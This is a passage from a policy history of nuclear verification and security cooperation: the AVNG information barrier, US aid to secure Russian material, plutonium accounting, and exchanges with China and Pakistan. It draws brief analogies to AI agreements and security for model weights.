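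If every piece weighs 4 kilograms and the threshold is 2 kilograms, the host could remove almost half the plutonium and still pass. A threshold just under the true mass would prevent this but would also tell the inspector roughly what the piece weighs. By 2001 the parties had not chosen a threshold, and Langner and colleagues expected it to vary from one stock of material to another.

An inspector who could change the threshold at will could soon work out the mass that the barrier is meant to hide. Each yes-or-no answer could halve the possible range, so twelve answers would be enough to locate a mass between 0 and 4 kilograms to within a gram. The AVNG prevents this because its operator can only press switches that select one of four kinds of measurement, three of which are for starting up and calibrating the machine.

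The rest of the barrier keeps the readings from escaping by other routes. Metal shielding blocks electromagnetic signals in both directions, and each connection carries data in only one direction. The computers have no hard drives and keep secret readings in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. A separate circuit called the security watchdog cuts the power if anyone tries to get into the system during a secret measurement.

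Even when it works correctly, the AVNG cannot show that a container holds a warhead component, because a plain lump of weapon-grade plutonium of the right mass would pass all three tests. This was acceptable for the Trilateral Initiative, whose purpose was to keep track of surplus plutonium. It would be a serious weakness in a treaty that limited the number of warheads, because a country could present lumps of plutonium for destruction and keep its warheads.

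### Why both sides must trust the same box

The inspector fears that the host has rigged the device to show "yes" whatever is inside the container. Confirming that the answers are genuine is called authentication. The host fears that the device will store or transmit the secret readings, and confirming that it will not is called certification.

The choice of who builds the device makes one of these tasks easier and the other harder. A host can readily certify equipment its own engineers made, but the inspector then has to authenticate a machine made by the party under inspection. If the inspector brings the equipment, the host has to search it for hidden radios and memory. The host will also be reluctant to let it leave the building afterwards, and if it stays, the inspector cannot be sure that nobody will alter it before the next visit.

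IAEA inspectors normally authenticate an instrument by measuring samples whose contents they have checked independently, ideally taken from the same stock as the items under inspection. They cannot do this when the items are secret, because checking such a sample would reveal what the information barrier is meant to hide. They have to use unclassified plutonium instead, which may be quite different from the plutonium in the secret items.

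The AVNG's designers dealt with part of the problem by giving it two modes. In open mode the inspector measures an unclassified sample and can see all the data, while in secure mode the equipment shows only a yes or no. The watchdog is connected to the measuring equipment only through the power supply, so the equipment receives no signal indicating which mode is on and should treat classified and unclassified objects the same way. A cheat could still program it to recognise a weapon component from its radiation. Langner and colleagues discuss an electronic simulator that would help with this by imitating the pulses from a detector. An inspector could use it to test the electronics with any signals he chose, without depending on the host's samples.

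Some design choices helped both sides, such as running simple software from read-only memory, which left fewer places where secret data could end up and less code for the inspector to check. On other choices, the two sides' interests conflicted. The first two prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared in secure mode but not in open mode, and the engineers lost a lot of time tracing them because secure mode provided no diagnostic information. Error messages would have helped, but they might also have leaked secret information. One suggested remedy was to display error codes only to the host, through another one-way connection so that the host could not use the display to tamper with the machine.

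### Ten years of prototypes

American experts demonstrated the first prototype at Los Alamos in June 1999. They mixed several technical approaches, from standard IAEA software on a desktop computer to a small custom-built machine, to give the Russians and the IAEA options to debate. A second prototype, demonstrated in the summer of 2000, took both kinds of reading at once, which shortened the time that secret data stayed in memory. It also measured six attributes instead of three. The second demonstration took place outside the Trilateral Initiative, though many of the same Americans and Russians took part.

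Next, the Russian institute VNIIEF built a machine called the AVNG in Sarov, with American funding and help from Los Alamos and Livermore. In 2001 the plan was for inspectors to use it at a new Russian storage site for nuclear material. VNIIEF tested it on plutonium samples made in Russia and demonstrated it in 2009, according to Smith and Macarthur (2019), in *AVNG*. The Russian engineers put the detectors in what was essentially a shielded room, where American designs used metal boxes, and they relied more on software to control access to the data. The greater reliance on software probably made authentication harder, because an inspector can check a simple switch more easily than a program.

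By then there was no inspection to use it in. The Trilateral Initiative had ended in 2002, after 98 joint events by the count of *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), and neither government had brought the draft legal agreement into force. Political priorities in Washington and Moscow had changed. White says that the dismantlement techniques developed under WSSX also "remain on the shelf for possible future use".

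The engineers had shown that a Russian institute could build an information barrier that worked on known samples, and that American and Russian experts could agree in some detail on what it should do. A friendly demonstration could not show whether the barrier would withstand a government determined to cheat or an inspector determined to spy, and the project ended for political reasons before anyone had to test this. An AI agreement could fail for political reasons too, even with a finished checking device. If the agreement has to wait ten years for the device, the governments that wanted it may no longer be in power.

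*Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020) is more sceptical of verification in general. Measures that only look rigorous can be an easily negotiated substitute for real ones, but they also give inspectors an excuse to enter nuclear sites, where informal observation and conversation may be very valuable. What Mikhailov valued most about the Joint Verification Experiment lends some support to this. For the host, however, such observation is a leak that no information barrier can stop, because the inspector still has to walk through the building to reach the device.

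### Later alternatives

Researchers have since tried to avoid recording secret design information. I-Connect007's *How to Dismantle a Nuclear Bomb* reports that a team led by Areg Danagoulian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested a method that sends a beam of neutrons towards the warhead. A filter made of particular isotopes physically scrambles the result. This would make certification easier, because even a rigged detector would receive only scrambled data.

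Others prefer to avoid radiation measurements. At a demonstration described by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), a speaker named Moon called them too expensive and intrusive, and said that tagging individual warheads raised safety and security concerns. His team had built two imaginary but realistic databases, one American and one Russian, each covering 25 kinds of warhead, to show how the two countries could track warheads through their records. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) adds a way to check that each update to such a database follows treaty rules without revealing its contents.

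Records are cheaper than neutron counters and reveal less, and researchers have proposed similar private checks for AI training runs. But cryptography can only show that a country's entries are consistent with one another and with the treaty, so somebody would still have to measure a few of the containers listed as holding warheads to confirm that they do.

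## 1991 to 2014: American aid to guard and count Russian nuclear material

When the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, Russia inherited the world's largest nuclear arsenal and an estimated 600 tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Soviet security had relied on watching workers closely and punishing rule-breakers severely. As the state weakened, gaps appeared in its fences and records, and American officials feared that someone would steal enough material for a bomb and sell it. Two American programmes, both much larger than the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange that gave the Russians advice, gave them equipment and money.

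### The Nunn-Lugar law

The larger programme is named after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. *The CFE Treaty Implementation Act* (1991) let the U.S. president take up to $400 million from the existing defence budget to help destroy, transport, store and guard Soviet weapons. The Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, had already asked for Western help with dismantling them.

The president first had to certify that the recipient was committed to investing substantially in the work, helping the United States verify the destruction of weapons, complying with arms control agreements and respecting human rights. The recipient also had to be committed to forgoing any military modernisation beyond "legitimate defense requirements" and to keeping material from old warheads out of new ones. These conditions were looser than they look, because the president had to certify a commitment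 rather than any particular conduct, and Congress did not define a legitimate requirement.

Spending began slowly. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (July 1992) that most of the $400 million was not yet tied to any project. Even so, Congress provided between $300 million and $400 million of defence money each year up to 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*.

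The Department of Energy ran the other programme, known as Material Protection, Control and Accounting. It began working with Russia in 1993 and focused on plutonium and uranium outside warheads, while the Pentagon focused on warheads and missiles. But in 1998 the Russian Navy asked the Energy Department to help guard its warheads too.

### What the money bought

The Energy Department upgraded buildings in two stages, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007). "Rapid" upgrades took six to twelve months. Workers bricked up windows, fitted stronger doors and locks, and put seals on containers, and the site barred anyone from handling nuclear material alone. "Comprehensive" upgrades took another 18 to 24 months and added motion detectors, cameras, a central alarm station and computerised records of the material.

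Warheads are especially vulnerable to theft in transit. The Pentagon paid to maintain 200 secure railcars for carrying them, supplied 15 armoured railcars for the guards, and bought shipping containers that could withstand small-arms fire. Guards at nuclear material sites received helmets, radios, bulletproof vests and winter uniforms. The Energy Department could not give them weapons or ammunition, or pay their salaries.

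By September 2006 the Energy Department had spent about $1.3 billion to secure nuclear material, mostly in Russia but also in nine other countries. The Energy and Defense Departments had spent another $920 million to secure Russian warheads, and reported that they had improved security at 62 of the 97 sites where they planned to work.

Results for nuclear material are harder to judge. The Energy Department reported that it had "secured" 175 of 210 buildings, holding about 300 tonnes of material. But it counted a building as secure once rapid upgrades were in place, so the 175 included 51 that had not received all their planned upgrades. The rapid upgrades offered little protection against theft by employees, which the department considered the greatest threat. The total also left out two sites where Russia assembled and dismantled warheads and would not let the Americans work. These sites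 probably held hundreds of tonnes of material.

Earlier reports used other totals. According to one GAO report, also titled *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, by February 2000 the department had installed security systems in 113 of the 332 buildings it thought needed them, and most of the 113 held only small amounts of material. The number of finished buildings is therefore a poor measure of how much plutonium was safe.

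### How to count plutonium

Guards and alarms are most useful against people who break in. An employee with a pass may be able to carry out a few grams at a time, and the site will notice only if it knows how much material it should have. Accountants work this out by choosing a boundary, such as the walls of a building, and comparing what should be inside with what they find there:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

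Suppose a store starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg, ships 90 kg and measures 528 kg at the end. It should have 530 kg, so 2 kg is missing. A thief may have taken it, but it may also be stuck in pipes or have gone out with the waste, or the measurements may be slightly wrong. The difference can also be negative, which means somebody has made a mistake.

At a large plant, measurement error can hide a theft. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg. That is ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as a significant quantity, roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. An employee could steal enough for several bombs, and the accountants would see a discrepancy no larger than the expected measurement error.

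The error in the plant's total depends on whether the errors in individual measurements cancel out. Suppose the plant handles its plutonium in 1,000 batches of 8 kg. If each measurement is wrong by about 0.08 kg, and is as likely to be too high as too low, the error in the total grows only with the square root of the number of batches, and comes to about 0.08 × √1,000, or 2.5 kg. But if one badly calibrated instrument reads 1 per cent low every time, the errors add up to 80 kg. This is why American teams asked about calibration as well as repairs when they assessed whether a Russian site could look after its equipment.

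Closing the accounts more often also helps. The same plant processes about 667 kg a month, and 1 per cent of that is 6.7 kg, so monthly accounts might reveal the sudden loss of 8 kg. They would be less useful against a thief who took 3 kg a month, or 36 kg a year.

Plutonium in storage is easier to track, because staff can measure it once, seal it in a container with a barcode, and then check the seal and count the containers. Seals are cheap and save a site from repeating a measurement that is never exact. The Americans also helped Russia run a national system that collected reports from its sites on how much material they held and what had moved.

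The equation cannot detect anything that happened before the first careful inventory. If an employee stole 5 kg in 1992 and the site first measured its stock in 1996, the opening figure left out the stolen 5 kg and the accounts balanced from then on. Anyone who starts counting a rival's AI chips after years of unrecorded purchases will have the same problem.

### What the Americans were allowed to see

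The United States wanted to know that Russia was using the equipment it supplied as agreed, and Russia wanted to keep foreigners away from secret buildings. *U.S.-Russian Cooperative Threat Reduction and Non-Proliferation Programs* (Steensma, 2003), a Pentagon auditor's testimony to Congress, describes the compromise for equipment used to eliminate missiles. American inspectors had to give 30 days' written notice, could make at most three inspections a year, and could visit at most two sites at once.

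Inspectors checked rocket propellant containers by comparing serial numbers with a list and noting each container's location and condition. They did not verify the contents because they lacked the equipment to open the containers safely. During two inspections, they still found that Russia had used some of the containers for a chemical the agreement did not cover. This was a minor case of diversion, and the inspectors could not tell how many containers were involved.

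The dispute over access to nuclear material lasted longer. The Energy Department wanted to enter buildings to check the Russian security designs and confirm that the equipment was in place. A 2001 agreement set out who could visit, how often and for how long, but it did little to help at the most important sites. Remote video monitoring later allowed work to go ahead in some buildings that American teams had not been able to enter.

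Russia accepted no arrangement for its two warhead assembly sites. In November 2004 the Americans showed senior Russian officials around Pantex in Texas, the only American plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, hoping for a similar invitation. Russia did not offer one. It also turned down help that required no access, which suggests that it objected to more than visits.

The Energy Department finished upgrading one site in 1998, but Russia denied the department's staff access from 1999 to 2002. When they returned, the equipment was in severe disrepair, and the department had to spend about $800,000 to fix it. Only later visits could show whether anyone was maintaining the system, because a photograph of it in 1998 would have proved just that the donor's money had paid for the intended equipment.

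In 2006 Rosatom, the Russian nuclear agency, refused to let GAO's auditors into any site under its control, so they visited four civilian institutes instead. Their findings about the weapons sites therefore rest largely on what American officials told them.

### A plant with nothing to process

The best-documented failure was a plant to dispose of rocket fuel. Russia had agreed to scrap many of its long-range missiles and asked for help disposing of heptyl, their toxic liquid fuel. In 1995 the Pentagon hired an American company to build the plant at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, to turn 30,000 tonnes of heptyl into industrial solvent. The plant was ready for testing in January 2002, but that month Russian space officials informally told the Americans that there was not enough heptyl left to run it.

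Russia had used the heptyl for commercial space launches and missile development tests. Between January 1995 and June 2002 it launched 102 heptyl-fuelled rockets, and Steensma estimates that they used about 12,500 tonnes. Engine tests may have used as much again. The Pentagon had by then committed $164.5 million to disposing of missile propellants, including $94.4 million for the heptyl plant and related transport. In February 2003 it decided to dismantle the plant and salvage what it could.

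The Americans had some warning. In December 1992 Russian officials said they planned to burn some of the heptyl, an estimated 3,000 tonnes only, in space launches. The United States made this more likely in 1993 by signing an agreement that let Russia sell launches to foreign customers. Yet the Pentagon did not list other uses of the fuel among the project's risks. The project's agreements did not oblige Russia to deliver any heptyl, set no penalty if it failed to, and gave the Americans no right to look in the storage tanks.

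Russia had found a better use for its heptyl and had no duty to say so. An audit of American equipment would not have caught this, because Russia did not divert the plant, which nobody ever used, and the heptyl had always belonged to Russia. GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2001) had judged the Pentagon's oversight of its aid adequate, with some limitations, about seven months before the Russians mentioned the shortage.

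Together, this and another failed project in Russia cost almost $200 million, according to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005). The Pentagon then tightened its management and began regular reviews with its Russian counterparts, in which the two sides could revisit a project's assumptions and make promises legally binding before spending more money.

### Paying weapons scientists

The United States also paid Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, so that poverty would not lead them to work for Iran, Iraq or North Korea. It paid some of them through science centres in Moscow and Kyiv, which other governments also funded. A senior scientist earned $20 to $22 a day through the centres, when the average Russian worker earned about $4.

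American officials tried to keep military research out of these projects. For example, they rejected a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads. Staff from the science centres interviewed scientists in private and checked timesheets, and Pentagon auditors examined a sample of projects. Institutes received 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit, which gave them time to hide any problems.

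More seriously, nobody checked what the scientists did when they were not working on American projects. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) found that three-quarters of the senior scientists on these projects in 2000 had worked on them for 100 days or fewer. Their contracts did not forbid them from spending the remaining days on research for their institutes, including Russian nuclear weapons research.

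The Energy Department had a similar scheme, which aimed to create commercial jobs. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) reported that only 37 per cent of the $63.5 million spent by mid-1998 had gone to institutes in the former Soviet Union, and most of the rest to the department's own laboratories. Some of the scientists paid under the scheme were still working on Russian weapons of mass destruction, and some projects might have passed on information useful for defence. Senator Jesse Helms called the payments "absolutely unacceptable" (Acronym Institute, 1999).

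Congress then barred the scheme from paying anyone working on chemical or biological weapons or the missiles to carry them. As GAO describes it, the ban did not cover people working on nuclear weapons. Congress also barred payments to people who had never worked on weapons of mass destruction, since they had no dangerous knowledge to sell.

That second rule was apparently hard to enforce. Another 2007 GAO report, also titled *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, examined payments to about 6,450 people and found that more than half had never claimed any experience with such weapons. Of them, 972 were born in 1970 or later and were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, so a program meant to keep old Soviet expertise away from other countries was also helping to train the next generation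 at some of the same institutes.

### Did the aid free Russian money for weapons?

Critics could make the broader charge that aid freed Russian money for weapons even if nobody broke an agreement. If the United States pays $10 million for a fence that Russia would otherwise have built, Russia has an extra $10 million for missiles. It has an extra $3 million if it would have built a $3 million fence, and nothing extra if it would have built none. The amount freed therefore depends on what Russia would have spent without the aid, which no audit can observe directly.

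Russia's record when it had to pay is indirect evidence that it would have spent little on guarding nuclear material by itself in the 1990s. American security aid therefore probably freed little money for weapons. At the site that the Americans could not visit for three years, staff let the new equipment fall apart. GAO told Congress in 2003 that the Russian government had not always paid its agreed share of the costs. In 2006, officials at three of the four institutes that GAO visited worried that they could not maintain their systems once American money stopped.

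The aid itself may have caused some of the neglect, which weakens the evidence. A government that expects a donor to pay has a reason not to spend its own money. At the neglected site, for example, the equipment decayed and the Americans paid again.

Help with scrapping missiles probably freed more Russian money for other uses than help with fences. Russia had promised to eliminate the missiles under arms control treaties, so without aid it would have had to pay at least some of the cost itself or delay the work. Some of the American aid also went more directly to the Russian government as tax payments, which it could spend on anything. The scheme for scientists later sent its money through tax-exempt organisations to avoid the taxes.

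The charge is strongest for the aid to scientists. The Arms Control Association's *Maintaining the Proliferation Fight In the Former Soviet Union*, which defends the Energy Department's scheme, reports that officials at three institutes credited it with saving their laboratory or institute from closure. This kept scientists from looking for work in Iran, but it also preserved institutes that Russia might later want for weapons work. American reviewers weighed this risk when they chose projects. They could limit it by picking civilian topics, but a scientist paid to do cancer research for part of the year could still design weapons for the rest.

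Russia grew richer, and in September 2006 Rosatom's deputy head said the country no longer needed American assistance and found it easier to pay for its own security projects. If so, later American spending was more likely to replace money Russia would have spent itself. The Energy Department still planned to spend about $438 million between 2007 and 2013 on helping Russia and other countries keep their new systems working.

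### Why the aid ended

The legal agreement behind the Nunn-Lugar work in Russia expired in June 2013. Russia had seen the agreement's terms on liability and taxes as an affront to its sovereignty, and it accepted a narrower replacement that left out the Ministry of Defence. American help with guarding warheads stopped at that point. The Stanley Foundation's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation*, a summary of an October 2014 expert meeting, says the change of agreement caused months of delay while Russian attitudes were hardening.

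Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and the American sanctions that followed further strained the cooperation. In December Russia announced that it was ending nearly all the remaining work on nuclear security. Yet most of the contracts already included no work after 2014, and Rosatom had said it did not intend to sign more. The conflict over Ukraine probably ended the cooperation sooner, but Russia had been losing interest for years.

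Russia complained partly that the relationship was unequal. American experts inspected Russian sites and decided what to pay for, and Russian officials never liked the visits. The United States also cut off cooperation on nuclear energy and science, which Russia wanted, but hoped to continue the security work, which the United States wanted. Several experts at the 2014 meeting doubted that this could work.

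Some upgrades were unfinished when the cooperation ended. At one site, workers had not finished installing several kilometres of new fencing, guard towers and sensors. At another, Russia withdrew before signing contracts for a $1 million project to move the guards closer to the material and a $300,000 update to the alarm software. GAO reported in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) that it could not work out what share of the planned upgrades at the 25 Russian sites was complete, because the Energy Department's records had gaps.

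### What lasted

American teams rated how well each site could look after its systems, in areas such as training, maintenance and budgeting. Between GAO's 2010 review and the last assessments, mostly from 2012 to 2014, the number of high ratings rose by about half and the number of low ratings fell by about half. Many sites still had low ratings in some areas, and some cameras supplied in the early years were already obsolete.

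Nobody outside Russia knows much about what has happened at the sites since 2014. Russia declined GAO's requests for interviews, and almost no Americans have been inside the sites. Russian regulations have improved, partly through a small American project that continued after 2014, but it is unclear how fully the sites comply with them. Independent experts told GAO that Russia had probably kept up its defences against outsiders but was probably doing too little to prevent theft by employees.

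One participant in the 2014 meeting thought the best and most enduring result was a Russian security industry. At the start, a single state-sponsored company handled physical protection, but two decades later dozens of small firms were competing for the work. These firms can repair and replace equipment without American help, and they have a commercial interest in persuading Russian sites to buy more of it.

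### A poor rival and a confident one

Russia accepted this help when it was short of money and worried about losing control of its nuclear material. Neither condition applies to China or the United States in AI. A government that can pay for its own security cameras has little reason to let a rival's experts check where they point. Even in the 1990s, when it needed the help, Russia kept American experts out of its most secret buildings.

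The confident Russia of the 2010s is a closer comparison. The people GAO interviewed expected any future cooperation with it to consist mainly of training and exchanges of information between equals, with little American money. Such exchanges cost less and are less humiliating for the recipient, but they give the donor less access. American money had paid for visits as well as fences, and American officials used the visits to check whether the fences were still standing. A state that doesn't pay for access has to offer something else in return, such as visits to its own sites. The Pantex tour shows that a rival may accept such a visit without allowing one in return.

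Some institutions in a rival state can lack money for security even when their government says it needs no foreign help. In 2006, when Rosatom was saying that Russia could pay for the work itself, three civilian institutes did not know how they would maintain their alarms. A small AI laboratory with valuable model weights and few security staff could be in the same position. The donor would have to persuade the government as well as the laboratory, because the government could stop the work, as Moscow did in 2014 even though experts at Russian nuclear sites still supported it.

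## 1990 to 2026: Why China and Pakistan received only simple nuclear protections

China asked for American help with nuclear weapon locks, known as PALs, in the early 1980s, about a decade before the Nunn-Lugar law brought aid to Russia. The request came through Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory. In 1982, as a private citizen, he became the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, and his hosts asked him about the locks. The Department of Energy refused to help, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026).

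An American official had described the lock in a public speech 20 years earlier, so the Chinese specialists could already have known the idea. They presumably wanted to learn how to build a good lock.

### What the laboratories wanted from each other

Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, visited China in March 1994 because the Soviet collapse had made him worry about nuclear material there too. At a civilian institute in Beijing, he found safety and security practices that were lax or non-existent. From talks with Chinese weapons scientists, he and his colleagues concluded that China relied on careful handling rather than design to keep its warheads safe. The warheads did not seem to be "one-point safe". A one-point safe warhead produces no significant nuclear yield if its explosive goes off by accident at a single point. China's warheads also seemed to lack insensitive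 high explosives, which are much harder to set off by fire or impact.

Engineers cannot add either feature to a finished warhead. Both affect the design of the part that explodes, so an American who explained them would have been giving advice on warhead design. China went ahead alone. Its scientists told Hecker that they needed a few more nuclear tests to improve safety, and they claimed success with insensitive explosives in a test in July 1996. The same series of tests also helped China develop smaller and lighter warheads. One of the tests took place in October 1994, while the weapons academy that ran it was hosting Hecker in Sichuan, and he did not know about it at the time.

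The Chinese were otherwise surprisingly open. In June 1990 they showed five American visitors around Lop Nur and other weapons sites, although they knew that only two were weapons scientists. The other three worked in or around intelligence. Pan writes in a history of American and Chinese nuclear diplomacy for *The Foreign Service Journal* that what such visitors learned about the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely. In 1994 a Chinese delegation asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return, and the Energy Department refused.

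Hecker proposed an exchange covering basic science, civilian work for weapons laboratories, control of nuclear material, and warhead safety. The State Department limited it to non-proliferation and the guarding and accounting of nuclear material. Officials from six government bodies supervised the work, and most officials in Washington worried about Chinese spying and possible Chinese help to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The main result was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998, which showed how alarms, sensors and material accounts could work as one system.

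The Americans had chosen the subjects they considered safest to discuss, but these were of direct use to few people at the Chinese weapons academy. Hu Side, its former head, later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on them. The academy wanted to collaborate on basic science, which would strengthen its research more cheaply than working alone.

### The Cox report

In 1995 a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an American submarine missile warhead. A House committee led by Christopher Cox concluded in 1999 that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. The committee also alleged that China was using the laboratory exchange to gather intelligence, according to *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023).

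The exchange is an unlikely source for the W-88 information, because its joint projects began only in 1997. But Chinese scientists had been visiting Los Alamos since 1978, so the dates do not rule out a leak through the wider contacts. Hecker says that in the nearly 30 years since the accusations of spying at Los Alamos, nobody has proved them, but he ran the laboratory for much of the period they cover.

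According to his summary, a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained secret warhead information by espionage, which had probably saved it time. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It urged the government to assess the value of scientific contacts, including for weapon safety and control, before ending them.

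American agencies and members of Congress discouraged further contact, but the Chinese government formally ended it. The accusations, which much of the Chinese public believed, had hurt the Chinese scientists as well. Even friends and relatives seemed to think the pioneers of the bomb had stolen their success.

In late 2003 Linton Brooks, who ran the agency that oversaw the American weapons laboratories, wrote to propose resuming cooperation with China. General Qian Shaojun, his Chinese counterpart, wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Brooks could get his colleagues to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration ever put both words in writing, and the weapons laboratories did not resume their exchange. By then the obstacle was the disagreement over how to describe the earlier cooperation,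 rather than the difficulty of the technology.

### Civilian sites and invented terrorists

Work with Chinese civilian institutes continued. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the United States and China improved protection at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. In January 2011 they agreed to build a Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security near Beijing, for training and for testing equipment. Pregenzer's *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations* (2011) reports that its test facilities would largely follow those at Sandia, the American laboratory where she worked, and that experts from both countries were working together on the design. The centre opened in March 2016. Pregenzer suggested that the two countries might also exchange advice on guarding weapons, since the principles are the same.

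It is uncertain how much of this help reached China's weapons sites. Hecker writes that the Americans cannot be sure, because they lost their direct connection after the Cox report. Elsewhere he says he believes the cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, since the defence side could learn from the civilian one, but this claim is harder to defend.

Between 2014 and 2020, Stanford University ran projects with Chinese nuclear experts, including six workshops in Beijing. The organisers avoided the design of security equipment, partly because Americans worried about leaking intellectual property. Brandt and Hecker also thought that China could by then build any security system it considered essential. The two sides could still usefully discuss what such a system should defend against.

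In August 2016, for example, young specialists from both countries played terrorists and invented ways for groups of varying ability to obtain radioactive material and spread it in an imaginary city. At a workshop the following year, participants developed some of these plots in detail and tested which arrangements of radiation detectors would have stopped them. Because the city was imaginary, neither side had to describe its own defences. The organisers admit that success is hard to measure. They point to good attendance and Chinese requests for more, which show goodwill rather than better security. The COVID pandemic interrupted the work in early 2020.

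Official relations had already worsened. In 2018 the United States severely restricted civil nuclear exports to China, citing technology theft and the risk of military use. In July 2026 the Center of Excellence, which the two governments had opened together ten years earlier, hosted a track II dialogue (talks between unofficial experts) on nuclear security. The subjects included using AI to detect intruders. NTI (2026), the American non-profit that organised the dialogue with two Chinese bodies, says that strategic competition has derailed official engagement on nuclear security.

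Hecker concludes that the cooperation of the 1990s was right and that the reaction to the Cox report was a mistake. The reaction deprived the Americans of one of their few ways of learning about China's weapons programme, and China modernised its arsenal anyway.

### Pakistan's detectors and guards

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Americans began to debate whether to help make these weapons safer (Squassoni 2005, *Nuclear Threat Reduction Measures for India and Pakistan*). The attacks of 11 September 2001 made the question urgent because terrorists now seemed more likely to get a Pakistani weapon. Pakistan had not made security a priority while building its bomb, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security in Pakistan*.

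*Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* (Lewis, 2010) puts the American assistance at roughly $100 million, about 1 per cent of all American aid to Pakistan over the same period. The Stimson Center counts more than $100 million by 2007 but seems to include a wider range of activities. The money paid for intrusion detectors, equipment to account for nuclear material, and portal monitors, which sound an alarm if someone carries radioactive material through a gate. Sandia trained about 200 Pakistanis, who went home and trained others. The Americans also helped Pakistan set up a programme to screen people who work with its weapons.

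Pakistan did not let Americans visit the sites or meet their staff. The equipment went to the Strategic Plans Division, the military organisation in charge of the arsenal, and the United States did not know where it ended up. In Russia, American inspectors had at least been able to read serial numbers. Washington could be less strict about portal monitors, which have little use beyond detecting theft. Press reports say the United States also openly supplied helicopters and night-vision goggles, which soldiers could use for many other purposes.

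### Article I and the kill switch

The United States did not give Pakistan PALs or anything else that would go inside a warhead. By some accounts that Lewis cites, the Bush administration decided that doing so would violate both the Atomic Energy Act and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In Article I of the treaty, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. They also promise not to assist a non-nuclear-weapon state "in any way" to make or acquire them. Under the treaty, only a country that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 is a nuclear-weapon state. Pakistan therefore remains a non-nuclear-weapon state in law, though by 2010 it had enough material for a hundred weapons or more.

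A supporter of sharing PALs could argue that Pakistan had already manufactured its weapons, and that adding locks would not produce more. An opponent could reply that a modern PAL is part of the warhead, so advice on fitting one would help Pakistan manufacture its next warhead. Both arguments are plausible. American officials were willing to help guard the buildings where warheads were kept, but they seem to have ruled out help with the warheads themselves.

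The treaty was a much weaker reason for refusing China. China exploded its first bomb in 1964, so the treaty counts it as a nuclear-weapon state and does not ban assistance to it. The Atomic Energy Act would still have restricted what American experts could explain. Lewis notes that determined administrations have got around such laws, as Nixon's did to help France. But France had tested a bomb in 1960, so that precedent is little guide to whether Article I would allow help to Pakistan.

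Pakistan had its own objections. Much of the public discussion was about a "kill switch", a back door that would let the United States disable Pakistan's weapons. Lewis suspects that Pakistani officials also worried about how much they would have to tell the Americans. Even negative guidance, of the kind France had wanted, would have required Pakistan to send knowledgeable people and describe its designs. Pakistan keeps the number and location of its weapons secret to protect them from attack. Reports of American plans to seize the weapons added to its concern about sharing information.

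Pakistan developed its own coded controls, which its officials have called the "functional equivalent" of PALs. Lewis infers from published descriptions that the crew probably enters a code in the cockpit or at the missile launcher to arm the weapon. If so, someone who stole only the weapon might be able to bypass the control, as with the first American locks. Pakistan did not need American engineers for the basic idea of a coded control, but its controls apparently lack the tamper resistance that makes a modern PAL effective.

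A better lock might have made little difference in peacetime, because Pakistan was thought to store the cores of its weapons separately from the other parts, and about 10,000 troops guarded its nuclear facilities. The danger was greater in a crisis with India, when the army might assemble the weapons and send them into the field with fairly junior commanders. Lewis warns that American help could make assembly and dispersal more likely. If Pakistani leaders feared that talks with the Americans had revealed where the weapons were, they might disperse them early or secretly keep a few assembled at all times.

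Lewis still judged the aid successful by most anecdotal measures. American officials have generally expressed confidence in Pakistan's nuclear security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons*, but they had no access to the sites and had to rely on intelligence and on what Pakistan told them. Luongo and Salik's *Building Confidence in Pakistan's Nuclear Security* reports that President Musharraf said in 2007 that the weapons were under "total custodial controls". He had just suspended the constitution, however, and had a strong reason to sound reassuring.

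### Ding's explanation

The United States told the Soviet Union about PALs at the height of the Cold War but later refused them to China and Pakistan, though neither was as dangerous an enemy. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks the technology explains much of this difference. His 2024 article *Keep your enemies safer* uses 20 interviews and archives to compare four cases with the United States as the donor: the Soviet Union, Russia after 1991, China and Pakistan.

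A donor can share a simple safety or security measure by explaining the idea. The recipient's engineers can work out the rest and use the measure without having to trust the donor.

A complex measure also requires tacit knowledge. Someone who has built a tamper-resistant lock knows which parts tend to fail and which shortcuts make the lock easier to defeat, and other engineers learn this by working alongside that person. That takes years, during which each side also has to work out what it can discuss without giving away secrets. Without such contact, political leaders may want to share a complex measure but have no practical way to do so.

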